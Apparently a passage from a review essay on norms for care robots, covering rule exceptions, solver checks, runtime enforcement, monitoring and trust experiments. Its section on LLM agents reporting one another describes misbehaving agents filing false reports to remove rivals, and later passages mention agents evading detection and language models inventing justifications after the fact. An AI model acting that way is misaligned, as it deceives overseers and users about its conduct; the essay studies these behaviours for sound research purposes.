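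De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. The first rule for mealtimes goes roughly like this:

1. If the patient is not ready to eat, remind her.
2. Unless she is asleep, in which case wake her gently within five minutes or, failing that, alert a nurse.
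3. Unless she is in REM sleep, in which case let her sleep and inform a nurse.
4. Unless she is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, in which case alert a nurse.

The medicine robot could have used a rule like this at the last bedside on its round. But "unless" is less clear than it looks. In the program that De Sanctis and colleagues run, an exception counts only if the conditions of all the earlier lines hold too. If $C_0$ to $C_3$ are the four conditions, the response in line $i+1$ applies when

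$$C_0\wedge\dots\wedge C_i\wedge\neg C_{i+1}$$

The last line has no further condition to rule out. A patient who is awake while her blood sugar falls therefore gets only a reminder to eat, because line 4 applies only to patients in REM sleep. In the rule language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the last exception whose condition holds takes effect regardless of the earlier ones, so the robot would alert a nurse at once. Two robots in the same home could therefore act differently on the same rule.

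De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately chose this reading for a training rule under which the robot encourages a flagging patient before it checks whether the exercise has hurt her. They add that the robot's main program should handle severe physical problems.

Some conditions are also matters of degree. Their program counts a room as too warm at 26 °C or above, so it treats a room at 25.9 °C the same as a cool one. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic for SLEEC rules, so that a statement such as "the room is too warm" can be partly true.

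### What a solver can find

Exceptions and deadlines give the makers one more reason to have a program check their rules. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate the rules into logic and pass them to a solver, a program that either finds a case in which all the formulas are true or proves that there is none. A case here is a timeline of events and measurements. The solver finds different faults by looking for different timelines:

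| Fault | Timeline the solver looks for | There is a fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | triggers the rule and obeys every rule | none exists |
| Redundancy | breaks the rule and obeys all the others | none exists |
| Over-restriction | contains something the robot should be able to do, and obeys every rule | none exists |
| Insufficiency | contains something the robot should never do, and obeys every rule | one exists |

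Their main example is a robot that helps people dress. Suppose one rule requires it to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Two others require it to signal as soon as it gets a request, and to open the curtains within 20 minutes of signalling. A robot that obeys these two rules always obeys the first, so the first is redundant. If the robot had 40 minutes after signalling, the first rule would no longer be redundant.

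Insufficiency is easy to overlook. Under the rule "open the curtains on request unless the user is underdressed", the robot is still allowed to open them when the user is underdressed, because the exception removes the duty to open them but doesn't forbid it.

Some rules conflict only in particular situations. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home robot that must call emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if the person does not agree, it must not call for four minutes. If the alarm goes off one minute after the robot finds someone who does not agree, the call is due by the third minute but forbidden until the fourth. They suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which removes the conflict but weakens the person's refusal even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would also remove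 the conflict while weakening the refusal less. A consistency check can't determine which repair is better, because both make the rules consistent.

The same rules had a worse fault. The robot would never have called for help for an unconscious person, because she could not agree to it. This resembles the earlier case of the robot that mistook an unconscious resident for a sleeping one, except that here software caught the problem before anyone fell. It did so because somebody had specified that calling for help must remain possible in that situation. With the fix, the robot also needs a new ability, which is to ask whether the person is all right and notice if she doesn't answer.

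Feng and colleagues report nine case studies of systems ranging from care robots to drones that look for diseased trees. Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules, which contained 62 faults, or about one for every four rules. That is a lot for such short rules and a good reason to use a solver, though it does not show how often the faults would have harmed anyone. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a version of the tool in which users choose which fault to look for and get a readable diagnosis of its cause.

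A set of rules can be consistent and still be bad. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates its rules into classical logic so that standard solvers can process them, and adds that the entire system still needs an ethical review.

### From checked rules to a working robot

Once the rules are sound, the makers have to show that the robot obeys them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a tool that compares the rules with a formal model of the robot's design. In their example, the engineers let the robot finish its current job before responding to an emergency. The tool produces a timeline in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the call for help comes after five minutes instead of four. The engineers can correct this before they build anything. But the proof covers the model, so it holds for the real robot only if the robot's sensors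 detect falls as reliably as they do in the model.

De Sanctis and colleagues apply the rules while the robot works. A separate program, the enforcer, reads the robot's sensors, finds the rules whose conditions hold and sends the robot the resulting duties, which override its plans. In 750 simulated situations, the duties always matched those the rules prescribe and took 76 milliseconds on average to arrive. With much larger artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses.

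The perfect score shows that the program applies its rules correctly. The program would have scored just as well with bad rules, because the expected answers came from the rules themselves. To judge the rules, the researchers interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC methods, but no patients or nurses.

An operator can replace the enforcer's rules while the robot is running, so this design does not settle everything in advance. Calinescu and colleagues list such changes as an open problem, because a robot should adapt to a new user's customs without losing the guarantees it had at delivery. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient changes her consent while a robot is monitoring her vital signs outdoors. Her new consent forbids the monitoring but another rule requires it, so the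 robot's controller gets stuck. The researchers found this conflict at the design stage because they had included a change of consent among the possible events.

### Watching for violations

The medicine robot's makers did not think of the custom of speaking quietly after a resident dies, so only people in the home would notice if the robot broke it.

*Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) surveys ways of determining whether someone is keeping to expected behaviour. It says that checking software in advance is often not feasible, because the people doing the checking may not have the program's code or specification, or because the check may take too much computation. A household that rented robots from three suppliers would probably not have their code or specifications.

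A run-time monitor compares events with the norms as they happen. For rule 1 (visit before nine), it needs only a clock and a record of visits. For rule 4 (no noise near a sleeper), it needs data on who is asleep and how loud the robot was, perhaps in a bedroom where the home does not allow microphones. One central program might read every log, or several monitors might each watch part of the home and share what they detect. Some designs account for monitor errors.

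Dastani and colleagues describe two strategies from computer security that would also suit a care home. A monitor can look for known kinds of violation or for any departure from normal behaviour. The second strategy might catch violations that nobody had listed, but it would also raise a false alarm if the robot was unusually quiet on the day after a death.

Peers do most of the monitoring of social norms. According to Dastani and colleagues, peer sanctions generally work in small groups whose members know one another and meet repeatedly. This describes a care home well, but not a marketplace of software agents owned by competing companies.

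### Agents that report one another

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests peer reporting among language-model agents in three simulations. In the first, agents market products on social media and compete for users' votes. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and users choose between them. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake whose stock can collapse. All the agents received written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Half were inclined to misbehave because of their instructions or their training on unrelated bad examples. Any agent could report another, and agents that were removed earned nothing afterward. Language models played the users and judged which agents had really broken a norm, so no people took part.

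The simplest mechanism removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports because they benefited when any competitor was removed, and compliant agents were removed almost as fast as violators. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent reported mostly accurately because it benefited when overfishers were removed.

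One remedy is to have a small language model check the accused agent's recent actions before removing it. But every report then requires a check, and a false reporter faces no penalty and can try again. Another remedy is to remove the reporter if the check rejects the report, but this punishes an honest mistake as harshly as repeated, deliberate lying.

Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave each reporter a reliability score. If the checker has confirmed $v$ of its reports and rejected $f$, the score is

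$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+f}$$

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused, and the system runs a check only when that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check. After one false report, the agent's score drops to 1/2, and its next report leads to a check only if another agent also complains.

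A dishonest agent can protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. With ten of each, it still has 12/23, or 0.52. In the final mechanism the penalty escalates, so that the first false report counts $k$ times, the second $2k$ times, and so on:

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

With $k=3$, the same record gives 12/178, or 0.07, and the agent's reports hardly count any more.

The table shows how well each mechanism singled out violators for removal. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better. The first three columns are for badly trained agents, and the last gives the lowest score across all 12 combinations of simulation and type of misbehaving agent.

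| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability scores, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

No mechanism did best in all 12 combinations. Removing false reporters did best in five, all with agents whose instructions encouraged them to abuse the reporting system, but it did worse than chance with the badly trained chatbots. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 combinations, and in eight they also used less computation for checks than checking every report did. They look like the safest choice for a designer who does not know what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

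These scores measure who was removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better, which is what a home would mainly want from a sanction. The mechanism would also be dangerous if the home used it for residents' complaints. With $k=3$, a resident with dementia who had complained wrongly three times would have a score of 2/21. Seven residents with her record would have to complain before anyone checked the robot, even though her fourth complaint might be true. Ye and Steinhardt designed the scores for competing software agents, and they should be used only for such agents.

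### Guidance outside the machine

Arnold and Scheutz argue that a norm does not have to be located inside the machine. Their "extended norms" build on the theory of the extended mind. *Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central* retells the theory's best-known example, in which Inga remembers where a museum is, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's thinking if it does the job that memory does for Inga.

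According to Arnold and Scheutz, norms can similarly depend on cues in the surroundings and on what people and machines work out while they act together. People and machines may even have to negotiate which norms apply in a situation. In the care home, a nurse might hang a card on a resident's door to show that nobody should wake them, or write "quiet today" on a whiteboard after a death. The robot could read the whiteboard and ask what "quiet" meant for its announcements.

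This suits norms that last for a day, which are too short-lived to justify a five-stage process. But a card can stay on a door long after the resident has woken up, and if she then misses her medicine, someone has to be accountable. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* also considers the ethics of the wider system instead of the single agent, and treats accountability as essential to judging outcomes that at first seem right or wrong.

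In their essay on normative competence, Hadfield and colleagues argue that people fill the gaps in their instructions by turning to courts and other bodies whose rulings the community recognises. They propose institutions that could guide large numbers of AI agents in a similar way. The organisations that now certify the identity of websites could also certify how an agent behaves. New "model specification institutions" would maintain a document of norms, publish examples for training, and answer agents' queries during a task. Democratic procedures, not AI companies, would determine who sat on the institutions' panels and juries.

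A jury won't always be sitting when the robot has a question, so such a service might predict what the jury would decide and regularly use real cases to correct its predictions. Agents would also have to know which institution their community follows. Sarkar and colleagues tested this in their fruit-harvesting game, but they had programmed the other players' behaviour in advance, whereas a real institution would first have to win people's support.

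The essay also gives a reason not to rely on sanctions alone. Compliance depends on how many more punishable acts an agent commits than a norm-following agent would, including acts that nobody notices. An agent that is good at avoiding detection could therefore be highly competent and still not comply.

### Where to put the checks

Verification depends on the group because a solver can only check rules people have written against purposes they have stated. Complaints are a good source of both. If a resident objects that the robot woke her, the staff can write an exception, run the solver on the whole set again and load the new rules into the enforcer. They should rerun the solver each time because a sensible exception can conflict with an old rule, as the ban on unwanted emergency calls did.

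Sanctions come too late for mistakes like an overdose, so the group needs checks inside the machine, and the makers should verify the dose check and the drawer lock before the first round. If the home relies on a reporting system, somebody should also test it for abuse beforehand, as Ye and Steinhardt did.

The makers could reasonably verify compliance in advance for norms whose violation does lasting harm and whose conditions they can state, and leave the staff to enforce the norms about the lounge and lowered voices. Rule 4 is harder to place because waking a resident usually does little harm, but at night there may be nobody nearby to notice.

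The evidence so far comes from rule sets, simulations and demonstrations, so this division needs testing in real homes. Researchers could put the same robot in several homes and keep the verified rules fixed in half of them. In the others, staff and residents could report violations and change the rules, and a solver would check the rules after each change. Observers would record every violation they found, who or what caught it first, how long that took, whether the harm was reversible, and whether any written rule covered it.

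With the homes' agreement, the researchers could also plant harmless violations, such as an unannounced visit to an empty room, to see how many staff report. The home could leave that norm to staff if they reported eight out of ten within a day, but the robot would need its own check if they reported only one in ten. If many violations were not covered by any written rule, that would be evidence against relying on verification. Letting each shift rewrite the rules would look like a worse option if many rule changes failed the solver's check.

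## Whether following norms earns people's trust

Malle and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people will not trust robots that fail to follow social and moral norms. They offered this as a premise for designing robots, but several experiments now provide evidence about it.

People feel trust and act on it, and a machine is trustworthy to the extent that it merits that trust. The night nurse trusts the robot if she lets its decisions stand without checking them. Let $a$ be the share of its correct decisions that she lets stand, and $b$ the share of its mistakes. A nurse with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$ trusts the robot less than a colleague with $a=0.95$ and $b=0.8$. But $a-b$ is 0.6 for the nurse and only 0.15 for the colleague, who lets most of the robot's mistakes through. A large $a-b$ should matter more to a home than a high level of trust.

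Trust in a machine's skill also differs from trust in its morals. The nurse may be sure that the robot can find room 7 but doubt that it would tell her if it dropped a pill on the way.

### How researchers measure trust

In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe how they built a questionnaire that separates trust in an agent's capacity from personal trust. They started with 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked people whether each had more to do with capacity or with personal trust. They expected two groups of words, but the ratings suggested four. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into between two and six groups and then named the groups. 74% of them made at least four groups, and the most common names matched the original four kinds of trust plus a fifth, benevolence.

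The current version has 20 items, which *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists in full:

| Broad kind of trust | Subscale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
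| Moral | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

People seem to distinguish the five kinds of trust more clearly when they sort words than when they rate a particular robot. Malle and Ullman report that the subscales often correlate above 0.5 and statistical analyses typically find only two factors. But in Ullman's dissertation, information about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence ratings more than the other ratings. People may therefore draw the finer distinctions when they have a reason to.

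Respondents can also mark any item "Does Not Fit". They do this more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items, which partly supports the sociological view that people rely on robots as they rely on a lift. If researchers treat these answers as missing data, the average moral score comes only from people who think the question makes sense.

*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the questionnaire's developers validated it on people who read sentences about a robot, so it may not work as well in real encounters.

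### Robots that keep or break the rules

The most direct test is Ullman and Malle's *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*. They analysed answers from 759 online participants, who each read about a robot in one of four jobs, such as choosing airport travellers for pat-downs. Some read that the robot complied with most of the airport's procedures, and that a month later it complied with all of them or disregarded them. Others read about changes in how often it completed its task, whether it needed prompting, or whether it gave the real reason for its choices. Everyone filled in a 16-item version of the questionnaire before and after reading about the change.

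News about procedures accounted for 13% to 23% of the variation in how far people's ratings moved, depending on the subscale. News about reliability accounted for about as much (6% to 24%), and news about prompting or giving reasons accounted for at most 3%.

Part of this result may only reflect what the word means, since anyone who reads that a robot disregards procedures will probably call it less "principled". But the information also affected ratings of how reliable and capable the robot was, so breaking rules apparently makes a robot look worse at its job too. The experiment can't show whether a robot loses more trust by breaking rules than it gains by keeping them, because going from following most procedures to following all of them is a smaller change than abandoning them. The rules were an employer's formal procedures, and unwritten customs such as lowering one's voice after a death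 might matter more or less.

*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in Denmark with a real robot about 32 centimetres tall. After the robot did something meant to damage trust, people's moral trust fell (p = 0.003), but the change in performance trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Technical problems with the robot spoiled ten of the 24 sessions, leaving only 14 participants, which may have been too few to detect a drop in performance trust.

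Some violations seem to do little harm. In an earlier card-game experiment described in *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025), participants had lasting negative feelings about robots' cheating and insults but found their swearing amusing. A robot that has to break one of two norms would therefore benefit from information about how strongly people insist on each.

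### Justifying a violation

Suppose the medicine robot visits silently, and the resident wakes and is alarmed to find it there. It could explain that it came to deliver her medicine, or it could justify its silence by citing the norm that nobody should make noise near someone who is sleeping.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants in total. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when participants thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the particular violation but still appreciate its general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

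Other experiments found much weaker effects. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot did something morally ambiguous and gave one of five kinds of reason, such as doing what is good, logical or normal. The kind of reason had no significant effect on trust, whether participants saw the robot on video or in person. But several of these reasons appeal to a value, so comparing them may not tell us much about the difference between a justification and a bare explanation.

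People also don't accept every reason a robot gives. In an experiment by Vonasch's group at the University of Canterbury, a robot offered people a cookie and $2 and said that it had eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible coming from a robot, so they suspected hidden drawbacks, trusted the robot less and accepted its offer less often.

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* asked people about several kinds of deception by robots. Respondents offered the fewest justifications when a robot concealed something about itself, and they also said most often in this case that someone besides the robot was involved.

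These results are encouraging for a robot that can look up the norm it followed. But a resident usually can't tell whether the robot acted on the reason it gives her. A language model that makes up a suitable norm afterwards might get the same credit, at least until someone finds out. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* similarly warns that an effective attempt to repair trust can lead people to trust a robot that is no better at its task than before.

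### Trust while teaching

Staff who taught a robot the norms of their care home would see the mistakes it made while learning. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) introduced a way to study this, in which participants teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting.

Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people either to teach such a robot interactively or only to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none. Compared with supervisors, teachers lost less trust at the start, trusted the robot more with additional tasks, and took more of the credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly.

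The experimenters controlled the robot's performance, so the teachers' extra trust presumably came from taking part rather than from any improvement in its behavior. A home might welcome that trust if it wants staff to be patient with a new robot. But a nurse who has taught the robot may stop checking it too soon.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports that asking users for corrections lowered their trust in a system and their impression of its accuracy. This may be because people notice more faults when their task is to look for them. If so, asking for feedback might improve $a-b$ even as it lowers trust overall.

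### Which norms people apply to robots

A robot that follows norms should earn people's trust only if those are the norms people apply to it, which may differ from the norms they apply to a nurse.

The evidence suggests that people treat humans and machines alike when either commits a straightforward violation. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports two studies in which people blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that kept it, by a similar margin for humans and machines. In a third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Residents who blame the robot for a missed dose may therefore blame the nurse less, which would be unfair if the dose was missed because she never loaded the robot's tray.

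People judge robots and humans more differently in dilemmas. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* used a dilemma in which doing nothing lets four people die, while acting sacrifices one person to save them. Across three studies, people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting. People could similarly blame the medicine robot if it stood still at a bedside because every option broke a rule.

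People care about whom a robot saves as well as how many. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports experiments in which people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of a robot that rescued the two people to blame for the accident.

These judgments can depend on how researchers word the stories and questions. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, people first attributed more intention and responsibility to a human for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed descriptions of mental states from the stories and clarified the question about responsibility, people attributed more intention and praise to both humans and robots for good consequences.

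Some people may not want the robot to decide such matters, however well it follows norms. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military, and trace the aversion partly to a belief that machines lack a complete mind. A better model of norms might not change that belief. The robot could instead leave more of the difficult decisions to the nurse.

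### How a robot's replies can change people's norms

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, raise the possibility that robots will change the norms they are supposed to follow. They showed 58 online participants videos of a humanoid robot in a laboratory with two computers. In one version, a person tells the robot to knock over the computer, and the robot asks whether to knock over the left one or the right one. In the control version, the person tells it to inspect the computer, and it asks which one. Before and after this video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer.

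The ratings rose about one standard deviation more among people who had seen the first version (1.03, 95% interval from 0.49 to 1.60). If the changes follow bell curves, a random member of this group would show a larger increase than a random member of the control group about 77% of the time. Participants' beliefs about what the robot considered permissible shifted by about the same amount.

According to Jackson and Williams, dialogue systems typically ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before any moral reasoning. A robot whose model of norms would never let it knock over a computer can therefore still sound willing to do so. Suppose a visitor tells the medicine robot to skip "her" dose, and it asks whether he means the resident in room 7 or room 9. A new care assistant who overhears this might conclude that skipping doses at a visitor's request is acceptable. To prevent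 this, the makers should have the robot check a command against its norms before it asks what the speaker meant.

The experiment does not establish that the robot's reply caused the change, because the groups also heard different commands. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the human's request might have had the effect by itself. A third group that heard the same command followed by a refusal would help to separate the effects of the command and the reply. The question also concerned only what the robot may do, so participants might have changed their answers because they inferred that the computers were scrap, without becoming more tolerant of damage to other people's property.

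A robot that deliberately tries to influence people may have less effect. Moral advice from a Nao robot did not reduce cheating in a dice game, according to an abstract in the National Science Foundation's public repository. One of the three kinds of advice, based on Confucian role ethics, did reduce cheating when a human gave it.

A robot that refuses a bad command also has to word the refusal well. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues showed 200 online participants videos of a worker making improper requests to a robot while a colleague was out of the room. The requests ranged from a playful prank to tampering with payment codes. The results favoured direct replies over hints and chummy remarks, which some participants found uncanny or irritating. But participants rated only the exchange, such as how appropriate and effective the reply was, so we don't know whether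 a direct refusal strengthens the norm or makes people trust the robot more.

### Which links in the argument hold up

The usual argument for giving machines norms is that shared norms make their conduct predictable, which helps people coordinate with them and hold them accountable, and that this leads to trust. The experiments mostly support a direct link from norms to trust, since people who read that a robot follows procedures rate it as more trustworthy.

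These studies provide less support for the intermediate claims. The trust questionnaire includes the item "predictable", but people can call a robot predictable without being able to predict its next move, and the argument depends on that ability. Yang and colleagues' games with pedestrians and vehicles measured coordination but not trust. Meier and colleagues' results suggest that people are ready to hold machines to norms, but accountability could fall if blaming the machine makes people blame its owners less.

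Much of this evidence comes from people who read short scenarios, watched videos or dealt briefly with an unfamiliar robot. Staff who depended on a robot for months would have more to lose from its mistakes and more chances to notice them. Many of the robots also followed scripts, so the results may not apply to language-model assistants, which compose their own explanations and can adapt them to the listener.

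### Good conduct or a formal model

None of these experiments shows that trust comes from a formal model of norms. Participants in Ullman and Malle's study read about what the airport robot did, not how it worked, so the robot could just as well have followed hand-written rules, run on a language model or had a human operator.

Even researchers who favour explicit norms expect people to judge a robot largely by what it does. In 2015, Malle and Scheutz suggested that people might credit a machine with some mastery of norms if it knew which ones applied in a context and could learn new ones and reorder them when the context changed. An observer could see all of this in the robot's behaviour without knowing whether it had a formal model.

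A formal model could still affect trust indirectly. It might improve the robot's conduct or enable the robot to give its actual reasons, and some people might be reassured just to know that it was there. To find out which of these matters, researchers could build two medicine robots that behave alike. One would act on an explicit set of norms and could report the facts and rules it had used. The other would run on a language model without such a set and write a plausible reason after each decision. The researchers would adjust the robots on simulated rounds until they nearly always made the same choices, then place them in 40 homes for three months:

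| | Robot gives reasons | Robot gives no reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit norms** | 10 homes | 10 homes |
| **Language model only** | 10 homes | 10 homes |

In half the homes in each group, the researchers would tell staff at the start how their robot worked. Staff would fill in the trust questionnaire every few weeks, and observers would measure $a$ and $b$ by recording which of the robot's decisions staff checked. With the homes' agreement, the researchers could also plant harmless mistakes. For example, a false sensor reading might make either robot treat an awake resident as asleep and postpone her glass of water.

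If the robots gave no reasons and staff didn't know how they worked, the two kinds should earn about the same trust. A clear difference would suggest that the researchers had not made the robots behave similarly enough. If real and invented reasons raised trust equally, a robot could earn trust just by giving reasons that sounded proper. If explicit norms raised trust only among staff who had been told about them, the increase would come from the description.

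The strongest support for formal models might be a finding that people trust both robots equally on average but that $a-b$ is larger for the robot with explicit norms. A nurse who has just been talking to a resident and then reads "resident asleep" in that robot's report can see at once what went wrong, whereas an invented reason might never mention sleep.
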